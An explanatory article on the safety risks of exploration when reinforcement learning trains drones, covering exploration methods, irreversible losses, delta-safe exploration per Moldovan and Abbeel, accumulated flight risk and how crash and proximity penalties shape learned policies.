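# Safety risks of exploration in reinforcement learning for drones and other physical systems

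## How a flying robot learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good outcome but cannot easily write down the rule that produces it. Fast flight is a typical case, because simple equations leave out some of the aerodynamic effects on a small drone in a tight turn.

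The program learns what an action does by trying it, so it must sometimes explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best. A bad trial in a video game may only lose points, but a bad trial on an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV, or drone) can damage or destroy the vehicle, its payload or whatever lies underneath. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the harm done during learning within a stated limit.

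### One delivery, step by step

A quadrotor, which is a UAV with four rotors, might have to carry a parcel from a depot to a garden two streets away. The drone's *state* at any moment consists of its position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and battery charge, and whether it still has the parcel. The controller issues an *action*, such as a thrust for each rotor. The drone then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance because of gusts, and the controller receives a *reward*. This could be +100 when the parcel lands on the lawn, −1 for every second in the air, and a large negative number for a crash. The *policy* is the rule the controller uses to pick an action from what it observes. An *episode* is one attempt, from take-off to delivery, crash or time-out.

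The standard model of learning by trial and error is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real drones satisfy this only if the designer includes enough information in the state. In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019) used the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor whose motors need about 250 milliseconds to go from rest to full speed. Their controller sent a new command every 20 milliseconds, so the motors were still responding to old commands when new ones arrived. The team therefore fed the last four states and commands into their model together.

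Learning aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and applies at every decision, so a flight controller that makes many decisions a second can heavily discount rewards only a few seconds away. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained policies to follow fast trajectories. Their reward subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the tracking error, a smaller amount for unusual commands, and 500 for hitting the ground, which also ends the episode. They set γ to 0.98 and ran the policies at 50 commands a second. A reward one second ahead therefore counts for 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% of its full value. A reward five seconds ahead counts for 0.6%, which reduces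 the crash penalty of 500 to about 3. That is reasonable for tracking a trajectory, but in the delivery example, the +100 is a minute away and would count for almost nothing. The designer would need a γ much closer to 1 or a controller that decides less often.

A flying robot can learn in several ways. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 50 simulated drones in parallel and adjusted the policy directly to favor actions that had led to higher reward. Lambert and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next state, then had a computer compare 5,000 random commands at every step and send the one with the best predicted outcome. Both methods depend on data from commands the controller has already tried.

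### Ways of exploring

The simplest exploration method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, the controller picks an action at random, and the rest of the time it takes the action with the highest estimated return. This suits a short list of actions, such as *north*, *south*, *climb* and *descend*. The random choice doesn't depend on where the drone is, so it is as likely to be *descend* over a greenhouse roof as over an empty field.

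Motor thrusts and velocities vary continuously, and there the usual practice is to add noise to whatever the policy commands:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here μ(s) is the policy's own choice and ε (unrelated to the epsilon above) is drawn anew from a bell curve at every step. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the de facto standard and report trying it on a robot neck that moves by pulling on tendons. They had to stop the run early because the rapid jitter was wearing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. The damage came from the sequence of commands, each of which was acceptable on its own, since the set-up already kept every tendon force between 10 and 40 newtons.

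Smoother noise reduces the jitter but makes the robot stray farther. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) used a simulated robot arm and hand to compare independent ("white") noise with noise in which each value resembles the ones before it ("pink", and more strongly "red"). When they drove the arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time, the gripper strayed an average of 24.5 cm from its start under white noise, 47.0 cm under pink and 61.4 cm under red, while the jerkiness of the commands fell 19-fold from white to red. They recommend fading towards red noise during training, which is sensible for an arm fixed to a table, but they also note that correlated noise can push a robot into the edges of its workspace. For a drone, those edges are walls and the ground, so smoother noise may well cause more collisions, though their experiments do not include a flying robot.

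Another family of methods deliberately seeks out the unknown. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts from a table in which every untried action gives the maximum possible reward and leads to a fictitious state that gives the same reward for ever. The algorithm plans the best course through this table, follows it and records what happens. An entry counts as "known" only after a set number of trials, when the observed frequencies replace the initial assumptions. Because untried actions are assumed to be so rewarding, the plan either earns close to the best achievable reward or reaches something unknown and so yields information. Brafman and Tennenholtz use this to prove that the number of steps needed for learning grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

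Now suppose that one of the untried actions is *fly at full speed into the hedge*. The table rates it as excellent. After the first crash the algorithm does write down the poor immediate reward, but the entry is still "unknown", so the table still promises the fictitious paradise straight after the impact. Given a replacement drone, the algorithm would have good reason to try the hedge again. The number of trials that the proof requires for each entry is at least

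$$\left(\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\epsilon}\right)^3$$

where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon in steps, R_max the largest reward and ε the error that the user will tolerate. For ten states, five steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is eight billion. The figure is an artefact of worst-case reasoning and anyone running the algorithm would choose a far smaller one, but for a crash even two is too many. Brafman and Tennenholtz expect their results to be of interest mainly in environments where a route leads from every state back to every other (*ergodic* environments), and a wrecked drone is not in one.

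All of these methods treat a fatal action like any other source of information. The controller avoids such an action only if its estimated return is low, and these estimates are least accurate where the controller has no data.

### Where learning sits in the control stack

How much damage a random action can do depends heavily on what the action is. Most multirotors fly on a stack of nested control loops, and a learned policy can take over at any level. *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, shows a standard cascade that runs from a position loop on the outside to an angular rate loop on the inside. Most of these loops are some form of PID controller, a classical design that corrects in proportion to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The inner loops are fast. The Crazyflie's own attitude controller, for example,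 runs 500 times a second.

| Level of the learned policy | A command specifies | Conventional control beneath it | Likely effect of one bad command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Thrust or voltage of each rotor | None | The drone starts to tip, and nothing else corrects it |
| Attitude or body rates | Total thrust and tilt, or speed of rotation | Sets the motors | A wrong tilt, which turns into sideways motion |
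| Velocity | Direction and speed of travel | Keeps the drone upright | Drift towards an obstacle |
| Route | The next waypoint | Flies the whole leg | A flight to the wrong place |

The PX4 autopilot offers an experimental module in which a neural network replaces the entire controller, including the part that divides thrust among the motors. *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more conservative arrangement that uses learning in the outer loop and keeps the ordinary attitude and body-rate controllers.

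A quadrotor has no natural stability. If its four thrusts do not balance, it rotates, and once it has tilted far enough, the thrust points sideways and the drone drops. A single random motor command lasting 20 milliseconds is often harmless because the motors barely have time to respond, but a series of them is dangerous. If the drone is given a random waypoint instead, its inner control loops still run at full speed, so it stays upright and flies there at a limited pace. Software or a person then has some seconds to check a map and reject the waypoint, but a waypoint on the far side of a wall can still destroy the drone.

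Lambert and colleagues used a real drone to train a controller that commanded the motors directly. They began with random commands, recording 394 data points at 50 commands a second, or about eight seconds of flight. They then ran rounds of ten flights each under the learned controller. Many early flights ended when the drone tilted past 40 degrees and an emergency stop cut the motors to limit the damage. After a collision, the motor settings needed for level hover shifted by more than 10%, so the learned model no longer quite matched the drone. The team abandoned a series at 75 commands a second after repeated collisions left the drone unable to take off cleanly. With only about three minutes of training data, they achieved hovers of up to six seconds. They cite the hardware's limited life as one reason for not collecting more data.

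The comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues is less direct evidence because it tested finished policies rather than random commands. In a simulator identical to the one used for training, motor-level policies tracked trajectories about as well as policies that commanded thrust and body rates. In a second test, with a more accurate aerodynamic model and a 20-millisecond delay, at least one of the ten motor-level policies crashed on each of the four fastest manoeuvres, while the body-rate and velocity policies completed all eight manoeuvres. Errors from a wrong model and from deliberate randomness reach the motors in the same way, and a fast inner loop absorbs some of both. This protection reduces agility. On the fastest manoeuvre, the velocity policies strayed an average of 177 cm from the path, compared with 15 cm for the body-rate policies.

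Placing the policy above a lower-level controller can also make learning easier. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (2023) reports that a policy setting motor speeds directly had not converged after 10 million steps on a simple hovering task, while a policy working above a PID controller learned the task and explored more of the space during training.

### How often a rare accident happens

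Flight controllers issue commands so often that even a small risk per command adds up quickly. At 50 commands a second, an exploration rate of 1% means one random command every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. Suppose one random command in a thousand leads to a crash and ordinary commands never do. The average risk per command is then only 1 in 100,000, but the drone executes 180,000 commands an hour, so the expected number of crashes is 1.8 an hour. If the risks were independent, the chance of flying for an hour without a crash would be about one in six.

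Kaufmann and colleagues trained each policy on 50 million interactions. At 50 interactions per second, that is about 278 hours of flight. At the same risk per command, that much flying would destroy about 500 drones. To reduce crashes to one per thousand flight hours, the risk per command would have to fall to 1 in 180 million.

Lowering the exploration rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the drone crash a tenth as often, but it also gathers random trials a tenth as fast, so the number of crashes per thousand random trials stays the same. Exploring by adding noise is worse in one respect, because it perturbs every command instead of one in a hundred. If the drone chooses a waypoint every five seconds instead, it makes only 720 decisions an hour, of which about seven would be random at a 1% rate. Each decision commits the drone for longer, though, so the risk per decision may be higher.

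Assuming a constant risk per command is a simplification. A command that is harmless at 100 metres can be fatal at one metre, and in some states no command can prevent a crash. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017) started a simulated quadrotor in random orientations and motions. Their learned policy hit the ground in 4 of 100 trials, and they note that recovery is impossible from some starts, such as upside-down at full downward speed. Because danger is concentrated in certain states, exploring at the same rate everywhere is a poor approach, and identifying those states can help make exploration safer.

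### The problem as stated in 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the best-known statement of the difficulty in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They ask how to ensure that exploratory actions do not lead to "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". One of their examples is a robot helicopter that may run into the ground or damage property. Epsilon-greedy and R-max, they note, make no attempt to avoid such situations. They add that methods which follow one exploratory plan coherently over a long period could do more harm than random actions. A drone stays roughly where it was if its random commands cancel out, but following a bad plan for ten seconds moves it somewhere else. The wandering gripper of López and Cruz is a mild physical example of this problem.

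"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues for optimism because avoiding the worst actions often takes very little knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. For the helicopter, the paper suggests a hard-coded override that makes it climb when it gets too close to the ground, which works as long as the designers have thought of everything that can go wrong. The paper also considers asking a human to approve risky actions, but concedes that the actions may come too often or too fast for anyone to judge, as they do at 50 a second.

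The same paper distinguishes harm done while learning from harm caused by a wrong objective. If the delivery drone earns reward only for speed, it may learn to fly just above people's heads, and more training will make it better at this. Fixing that requires a different reward. But a drone with a good reward, on its way to an excellent policy, can still fly into a window in its second hour because it had to find out what a hard left turn does. Tests of the finished policy will not reveal that accident. López and Cruz, like Raffin and colleagues, switch off the exploration noise when they evaluate a policy, so a good test score does not show how many machines broke during training.

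A training run without a single crash does little to guarantee safe flights later in different weather or with a heavier parcel. Amodei and colleagues treat failures under changed conditions as a separate problem from unsafe exploration. The two are closely related for drones, because the usual way to avoid crashes while learning is to train away from the real aircraft. According to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), developers typically train policies in simulation and keep them fixed in flight. The same paper identifies safety and the scarcity of data as the two obstacles to learning on the real aircraft.

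## Irreversible loss and the assumption that mistakes can be undone

The proof behind R-max works only if a controller that has made a mistake can go back and try again. A drone often cannot. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To guarantee a near-optimal policy, an exploration method needs repeated trials of every action that might matter.
2. Repeated trials require an ergodic environment, in which the controller can always get back to the state where the action is available.
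3. A drone that has crashed cannot get back to any other state.
4. So the guarantee does not cover a drone that can crash.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that physical systems in general do not let an agent undo every mistake. They object that other authors present ergodicity, which means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in practical problems. A crash is the obvious violation, but they also mention a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift back up and is stuck there even though nothing has broken. A drone is similarly stuck if it drifts so far downwind that its remaining charge cannot bring it home.

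Without its guarantee, R-max might still learn to fly well without wrecking anything first, but no theorem shows that this is likely.

### Do the premises hold?

R-max strictly needs repeated trials because trying one entry in its table gives it no information about the others. A person learning to fly can infer that a wall is dangerous without hitting it, and a controller can make the same kind of inference if its model links similar states. Moldovan and Abbeel regard this as critical for safety because it lets the controller learn that an action is dangerous before taking it. This reduces the need for repeated trials, but any guarantee then holds only if the links are right, and there is no data to check them near an unfamiliar obstacle.

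Learning also doesn't require full ergodicity. A delivery drone only needs to be able to return to the states where it still has something to learn, not to every treetop. It doesn't have to fly back itself, since a person can carry it back to the pad after a bad landing and a simulator can simply reset it. So learning needs only a weaker form of the second premise, that there is some way back, whoever or whatever provides it.

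A crashed drone cannot fly home, but its owner can buy another. In the model, this adds a transition from *crashed* to *new drone at the depot*, which makes the environment ergodic again. This objection to treating crashes as irreversible is mathematically sound, and for very cheap drones it sometimes holds in practice too. A later section describes a project that relied on survivable crashes. Whether the objection holds in other cases depends on what the mistake destroyed.

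### Four kinds of loss

Bragg and Habli explain in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018) that safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm to people, assets or the environment. They add that a wrong decision does not always cause harm. The mildest result is a *bad reward*. For example, a drone takes a slow route and delivers a parcel two minutes late, but its next flight is unaffected. Any learner has to accept some bad rewards, and Bragg and Habli note that it can learn as much from a negative outcome as from a positive one.

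*Repairable damage* interrupts the learning and may change the machine. On 30 September 2025, a drone returning from an oil and gas platform lost its engine on the final approach to a Yorkshire airfield. It landed hard, its landing gear collapsed and its propeller struck the ground, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). A workshop can often repair such damage, but the aircraft may fly slightly differently afterwards, as Lambert and colleagues found with their Crazyflie.

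*Loss of the vehicle or its payload* stops the trials until somebody pays for a replacement. In June 2020 a British police pilot trying to dismiss an error message pressed the wrong button and switched off the engines in flight. This was human error and involved no learning, but DroneXL's *Pilot presses wrong button and crashes $85,000 police drone* (2021) gives an idea of the price. At $85,000 each, the 500 or so drones lost in the training run worked out earlier would cost $42.5 million. The payload can be harder to replace than the aircraft. For example, a hospital may not be able to take a second tissue sample.

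*Harm to third parties* affects people who never agreed to the experiment. On 1 June 2026 a police drone fell onto a residential street in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, while officers were searching for suspects. UKNIP's *Police Drone Crash in West Bridgford Could Have Killed* (2026), a news report on the AAIB's investigation, says the DJI Matrice 300 weighed 7.2 kg and fell about 380 feet (116 metres). The cause was mechanical and unrelated to learning. One of the drone's motor arms folded in the air. The pilot had unfolded the arms at the start of his shift, and the checklist did not require him to check their locks again before each flight.

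The same drone model had failed in the same way before. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M300* (2022) describes a November 2021 accident in Chester in which an arm folded forwards, two sets of propeller blades collided, and the resulting thrust imbalance caused a loss of control. A learned controller with direct access to the motors could create such an imbalance on an intact aircraft by sending the four motors the wrong commands for long enough.

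Flight data from West Bridgford showed the drone descending at 3,740 feet per minute (19 metres per second) about 250 feet above the ground. At that speed, the 7.2 kg drone had about 1,300 joules of kinetic energy, as much as if it had been dropped from 18 metres. The investigators thought it could have sped up further before impact. The crash happened at 4.23 in the morning and nobody was hurt, but the AAIB considered fatal injuries likely if the drone had struck a person.

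The objection that a lost drone can be replaced fails when third parties are at risk. In November 2024, a small DJI Avata 2 in Surrey stopped responding to its controls, flew over a football match in progress and entered a spectator stand. It hit nobody, and the operator told the AAIB that the manufacturer had agreed to replace it under warranty. If it had hit a spectator, the manufacturer could still have replaced the drone, and in an MDP whose states describe only the drone, this would be the same return to normal.

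In a large fleet, losing one drone may matter little to the operator but still cause irreversible harm to a bystander. In March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 over Durham miscalculated its position and climbed out of its permitted area. Its motors cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the zone that the organisers had kept clear of people, according to the AAIB. The operator lost less than 0.2% of the swarm, but the falling drone could have injured anyone standing near the hedge.

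### A definition based on getting home

Designers cannot demand a certain return from every flight, because there is always a small chance of some unlucky sequence of events that breaks the machine. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a *safety level* δ between 0 and 1. A policy is *δ-safe* if, when someone recalls the vehicle at a random time, it can get home with a probability of at least δ. In symbols, an outbound policy π_o is δ-safe if

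$$\exists\, \pi_r \ \text{such that}\ \ E_{\beta}\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\, E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big] \Big] \ \geq\ \delta$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- s₀ is home, where the vehicle starts and to which it must return.
- T is the recall time, and S_T is whatever state the vehicle is in at that moment.
- π_r is the return policy, which takes over at time T. The symbol ∃ means that at least one suitable return policy must exist.
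- B equals 1 if the vehicle ever reaches home and 0 if it never does, so the average of B is the probability of getting home.
- P stands for the transition probabilities, in other words how the vehicle and its surroundings really behave. Nobody knows these exactly, so the *belief* β assigns a probability to each possible version of P.
- Each E is an average. The innermost one covers return flights from S_T, the next covers outbound flights and recall times, and the outermost covers the possible versions of P.

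Suppose that when the delivery drone is recalled, it is over a park with probability 0.7 and in a narrow courtyard with probability 0.3. It gets home with probability 0.99 from the park and 0.8 from the courtyard, so its overall probability of getting home is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.933. The policy is therefore δ-safe for δ = 0.9 but not for δ = 0.95. If the environment is ergodic, every policy is δ-safe for every δ.

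For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the chance of a recall is 1 − γ at every step, where γ is also the discount factor. If γ is 0.999, the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average.

The definition sets no limit on how long the return may take, and in West Bridgford the time would have mattered. The pilot got the first warning to land on his controller when the drone was about 355 metres from its take-off point, and he began to bring it back, according to a second report from UKNIP (2026). Nine seconds later more warnings appeared, including one for a propulsion fault. To get back in that time, the drone would have had to average 39 metres per second, or about 140 km/h. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework also supports a stricter condition, that the return be possible within a fixed number of steps.

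A drone that injures somebody and then flies home still meets the definition, because B records only the arrival. A designer who anticipates this problem can close the gap by including injuries in the state, so that "home" means *at the depot with nobody hurt*. No return policy can reach that state after an injury.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

The formula is awkward to compute, and Moldovan and Abbeel show with three small counter-examples why more intuitive versions will not do.

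Listing the safe states and forbidding the rest does not always work, because whether a state is safe can depend on the policy. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an MDP in which two policies take the same first action from the same start and pass through the same next state. One policy is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other is certain to reach a dead end, so no label on the shared state can be right for both. Safety can also depend on how often a drone visits a state. Suppose that gusts in a gap between two buildings wreck a drone on one pass in 20. The drone has a 95% chance of surviving one pass, but only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Sets of safe states are still useful where engineers can put a firm bound on the gusts, and the methods that block unsafe commands in flight build on such a set.

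In the formula, "there exists a return policy" comes before the averages because a single return policy has to work across all the versions of the world that the belief allows. The second counter-example shows why it is not enough to require that a way home probably exists. The vehicle can enter a place with two possible exits, one of which certainly leads home, but each is equally likely to be the right one. For example, a drone might be in a walled yard with two openings, one of which has a fine wire across it that the camera cannot see. A safe route exists in every version of the world, but the drone still has an even chance of flying into the wire.

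The third tempting shortcut, averaging the possible dynamics and planning with the result, can overstate the chance of recovering from a mistake. Suppose that a drone at the bottom of a shaft has to climb out against a downdraught. Its motors are either strong enough to succeed every time or too weak to ever succeed, and both cases are equally likely. If the first attempt fails, all the others will too, so the chance of getting out is 50% however many times the drone tries. In the averaged model, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so ten attempts get the drone out with a probability of 99.9%.

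### Too hard to solve exactly

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no known algorithm can decide every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold together, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true.

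The proof turns any 3SAT puzzle into a map. The way home leads through one checkpoint for each condition in the puzzle. Each checkpoint has three gates, and a gate opens only if its statement is true. The belief gives every combination of true and false the same probability, so a vehicle that has left home has some chance of getting back if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always decide quickly whether the trip was safe could therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

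This result concerns the worst case, and real terrain may be easier. But it does rule out a general, efficient and exact method, unless 3SAT can be solved efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check. Any policy that meets it is δ-safe, but the condition also excludes some safe policies.

### The two-step algorithm

The stricter condition uses average dynamics after all, but it subtracts something for uncertainty. For each action *a* in each state *s*, the correction is

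$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_{\beta}\Big[\min\big(0,\ P_{s,a,s'} - E_{\beta}[P_{s,a,s'}]\big)\Big]$$

For each possible next state s′, the correction compares the true probability of reaching s′ with its average under the belief, keeps only the shortfalls, and averages them. If an action's result is fully known, the correction is zero. If a move either always works or never works, and the belief gives it a probability *p* of working, the correction is −2*p*(1 − *p*). Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, with this correction, the averaged model's estimate is never higher than the true probability of getting home.

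The shaft example shows how this repairs the third shortcut. Here *p* is 0.5, so each attempt carries a penalty of 0.5. The averaged model needs two attempts on average, for a total penalty of 1, which cuts the estimated chance of escape from 100% to zero. The true chance is 50%, so the correction is pessimistic. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the way back is open with a probability of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.25 attempts with a penalty of 0.32 each, so the estimated chance of return is 0.6. This puts the probability of failure at 0.4 instead of 0.2, which matches their remark that the method overestimates it by a factor of two.

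With this correction the problem splits into two steps:

1. The algorithm finds the best return policy from every state. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching home and pays the correction for every uncertain action on the way. The total is a cautious estimate of the chance of getting home from that state.
2. It then finds the outbound policy with the highest reward and exploration bonus, subject to the condition that the average estimate at the time of recall, after corrections for the outbound trip, is at least δ.

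Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, solves both steps. The vehicle takes one action, updates its belief with what it observes and repeats the calculation. The exploration bonus can come from R-max or a similar method, so the algorithm can be added as a constraint to existing exploration methods.

### Results on grids and on Mars

The evidence comes from simulated ground exploration, not from drones. In the first experiment, each square of a grid has a random height from 1 to 5. A rover can see the heights of neighbouring squares and drop any distance, but it can climb only one level at a time. An R-max explorer, adapted to head for places with many unseen neighbours, got stuck in pits. In one small world, the constrained explorer at first rejected a move because it knew of no way back, then reclassified the move as safe after seeing more of the map.

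Moldovan and Abbeel then generated random grids, from 1,000 of the smallest size (10 × 10) to 20 of the largest (40 × 40). The constrained explorer uncovered a larger fraction of the squares than the unconstrained ones, because a rover that gets stuck stops learning. Moldovan and Abbeel call this result somewhat counter-intuitive.

In the second experiment, they used satellite elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, and it explored for 15,000 steps. They measured success by how much the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, of the rover's terrain model fell.

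| Explorer | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. The constrained rover learned 2.4 times as much as the unconstrained one even at the cautious level of 0.98, and 11 times as much at 0.70. A level of 1.0 was impossible. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried a constraint of 0.98 based on average dynamics without the correction, and the rover did as poorly as it had with no constraint, so the third counter-example matters in practice.

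These figures come from one landscape full of traps for this particular rover, and the benefit would probably be smaller on gentler terrain. Whether safety also helps learning depends on the kind of loss, too. A rover stuck in a crater harms only its own mission, so a constraint that keeps it out of craters also helps it learn. Keeping a drone away from a busy street protects the people there but may well slow its learning.

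Planning time is another obstacle for aircraft. Each decision took 5.9 seconds, so a controller that sends 50 commands a second would miss almost 300 while planning the next one. Modern computers and software would reduce the delay, but the grid had only 5,000 squares, and a drone has far more possible states because its velocity, tilt and rotation matter as well as its position. The method is much better suited to choosing waypoints than to controlling motors.

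### Small risks over many flights

In Moldovan and Abbeel's published procedure, each new plan treats the vehicle's current position as home, so the safety level δ limits the risk of each plan but not the total risk of the expedition. Risk also accumulates when a drone makes many separate flights. If each flight has a probability δ of a safe return, independently of the others, the drone survives *n* flights with probability δⁿ. At δ = 0.98, the probability of survival falls to about one half after 34 flights.

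| Chance of return per flight | Flights until survival is about 50% | Chance of surviving 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 99% |

Police forces in England and Wales completed 82,624 drone flights in the 12 months to 31 May 2026, according to UKNIP. If each flight had a 99.9% chance of ending with the drone's return, the forces would have expected to lose about 83 drones. To reduce the expected loss to one drone a year, that chance would have to be about 99.9988%. These were ordinary flights rather than learning runs, but they show how many flights even a modest national programme involves.

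Treating flights as independent is a simplification. A learning drone may become safer with practice, so that most of the risk lies in its early flights. Uncertainty about the risk also changes the odds of survival. Suppose a drone is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden defect that causes a crash in one flight out of 500. The average risk on its first flight is again 0.1%, but its chance of surviving 693 flights is 62%, not the 50% it would be if every flight carried an independent 0.1% risk, because a sound drone never crashes. If an operator has a hundred drones that either all have the defect or all lack it, the operator is equally likely to lose most of them or none of them over 693 flights each.

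Confirming that a risk is small also takes many flights. To show with 95% confidence that a drone's return rate is at least 99.9%, an operator needs about 2,995 flights in a row without a loss, all with the same policy. A drone with a true return rate of 99.9% has a 5% chance of completing that many. Showing a return rate of 99.999% takes about 300,000 flights, which would take all the police forces of England and Wales together more than three and a half years at the rate quoted above.

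## How penalties near hazards change what is learned

Engineers teach a drone to avoid crashes by subtracting two kinds of hazard penalty from its reward. A *crash penalty* is subtracted once, at the moment of collision. A *proximity penalty* is subtracted at every step the drone spends close to something it could hit, and it usually grows as the distance shrinks.

Some drone projects penalize crashes but not proximity to obstacles. The reward in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) subtracts 4 for a crash, and its other terms concern progress, accurate passage, gentle rotation and smooth commands. Other projects penalize both. *SaferSAC* (Su and Zhu, 2026) subtracts 20 for a crash and adds a penalty that starts when the nearest obstacle is five metres beyond the collision distance and rises steadily until contact.

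These numbers need care. A badly chosen one can produce a drone that refuses to take off, or one that crashes on purpose.

### Two routes to one garden

Suppose that a delivery earns the drone 50 points, every step in the air costs 1, and a crash costs *C* and ends the episode. Staying on the pad earns 0, and there is no discounting. Two routes lead to the garden:

- The short route takes 10 steps. From the third step to the eighth, the drone flies through a gap between two buildings, with a 1% chance of crashing on each of these six steps.
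- The detour takes 16 steps and carries a total crash risk of 1%, all of it on the eighth step.

The drone gets through the gap with a probability of 0.99⁶, or 94.15%, so it crashes on 5.85% of its short flights. Because a crash cuts a flight short, the short route lasts 9.73 steps on average and the detour 15.92. The expected returns are

$$V_{\text{short}} = 50(0.9415) - 9.73 - 0.0585\,C \approx 37.34 - 0.0585\,C$$

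$$V_{\text{detour}} = 50(0.99) - 15.92 - 0.01\,C = 33.58 - 0.01\,C$$

The short route has the higher return when *C* is below about 77, and the detour has the higher return when *C* is between about 77 and 3,360. Above that, the detour's return is negative, and the drone does best to stay on the pad.

| Crash penalty *C* | Short route | Detour | Best policy | Crashes per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
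| 0 | 37.3 | 33.6 | Short route | 59 |
| 50 | 34.4 | 33.1 | Short route | 59 |
| 100 | 31.5 | 32.6 | Detour | 10 |
| 1,000 | −21.2 | 23.6 | Detour | 10 |
| 5,000 | −255.3 | −16.4 | Stay on the pad | 0 |

Changing the penalty between the thresholds has no effect. Raising *C* from 100 to 3,000 still leaves ten crashes per thousand orders. At 5,000, both the crashes and the deliveries stop. Real airspace offers many routes between these two, some only centimetres apart, so the effect of a penalty is usually more gradual than in the table.

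Refusing to fly can be the right answer. If a delivery is worth $5, one point is worth 10 cents and a penalty of 3,360 points represents a drone costing $336. An operator with a more expensive drone loses money by flying at a 1% crash rate. For the $85,000 police drone, the matching penalty would be 850,000 points, and lowering it to make the drone fly would only hide the expected loss. A safer route helps because it raises the penalty at which the drone refuses to fly, which is roughly 34 divided by the crash risk. At a risk of one in 100,000, that threshold would be about 3.4 million points, well above the police drone's penalty.

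Refusing to fly is harder to justify while a drone is still learning. Suppose that an unskilled drone crashes on 30% of its detours, again on the eighth step. Its expected return from the detour is then 21.4 − 0.3*C*, which is negative for any *C* above about 71. With a penalty of 100, a skilled drone should take the detour, but the unskilled drone has a higher expected return if it stays on the pad, where it gets no practice. Exploration will still make it take off now and then, but each of these flights will most likely confirm that flying has a lower return than staying on the pad.

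### When a crash is the cheapest way out

A crash penalty can also be too small compared with the penalty for flying on. Suppose the drone is lost, with 200 steps left before the time-out. It loses 1 point per step and would lose 50 for a crash. Flying until the time-out loses 200 points, while hitting the nearest wall loses little more than 50. The policy with the highest return therefore steers into the wall. It would do so even if the drone could deliver the parcel on the last step, because the 50-point delivery reward would only raise the return to −150. With these numbers, crashing gives a higher return than delivering whenever the garden is more than about 100 steps away.

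To prevent deliberate crashes, the penalty has to exceed the largest loss that a crash could avoid, which is 200 here. A penalty of 500, for example, works for the skilled drone because it is above that threshold and far below the 3,360 at which the drone stops flying. No penalty works for the beginner, which does not take off at any penalty above 71 and, once lost, crashes on purpose at any penalty below 200.

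Designers can instead pay the drone for each step it survives, but that creates the opposite problem. At +1 a step, hovering for 200 steps earns four times as much as a delivery. A milder version can arise from how a designer writes a proximity term. In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a crash costs a quadrotor 10 points, and at every step the drone also earns

$$r = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-k d^2}\right)$$

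where *d* is the distance to the nearest point in the surroundings, and λ and *k* are positive constants. Multiplying this out gives a fixed bonus of λ per step minus a proximity penalty of λe^(−kd²). If every episode had the same length, the bonus would make no difference. When a crash or an arrival ends the episode, it rewards the drone for staying in the air, in open space, for as long as possible. Whether that outweighs the reasons to move on depends on the weights of the other terms.

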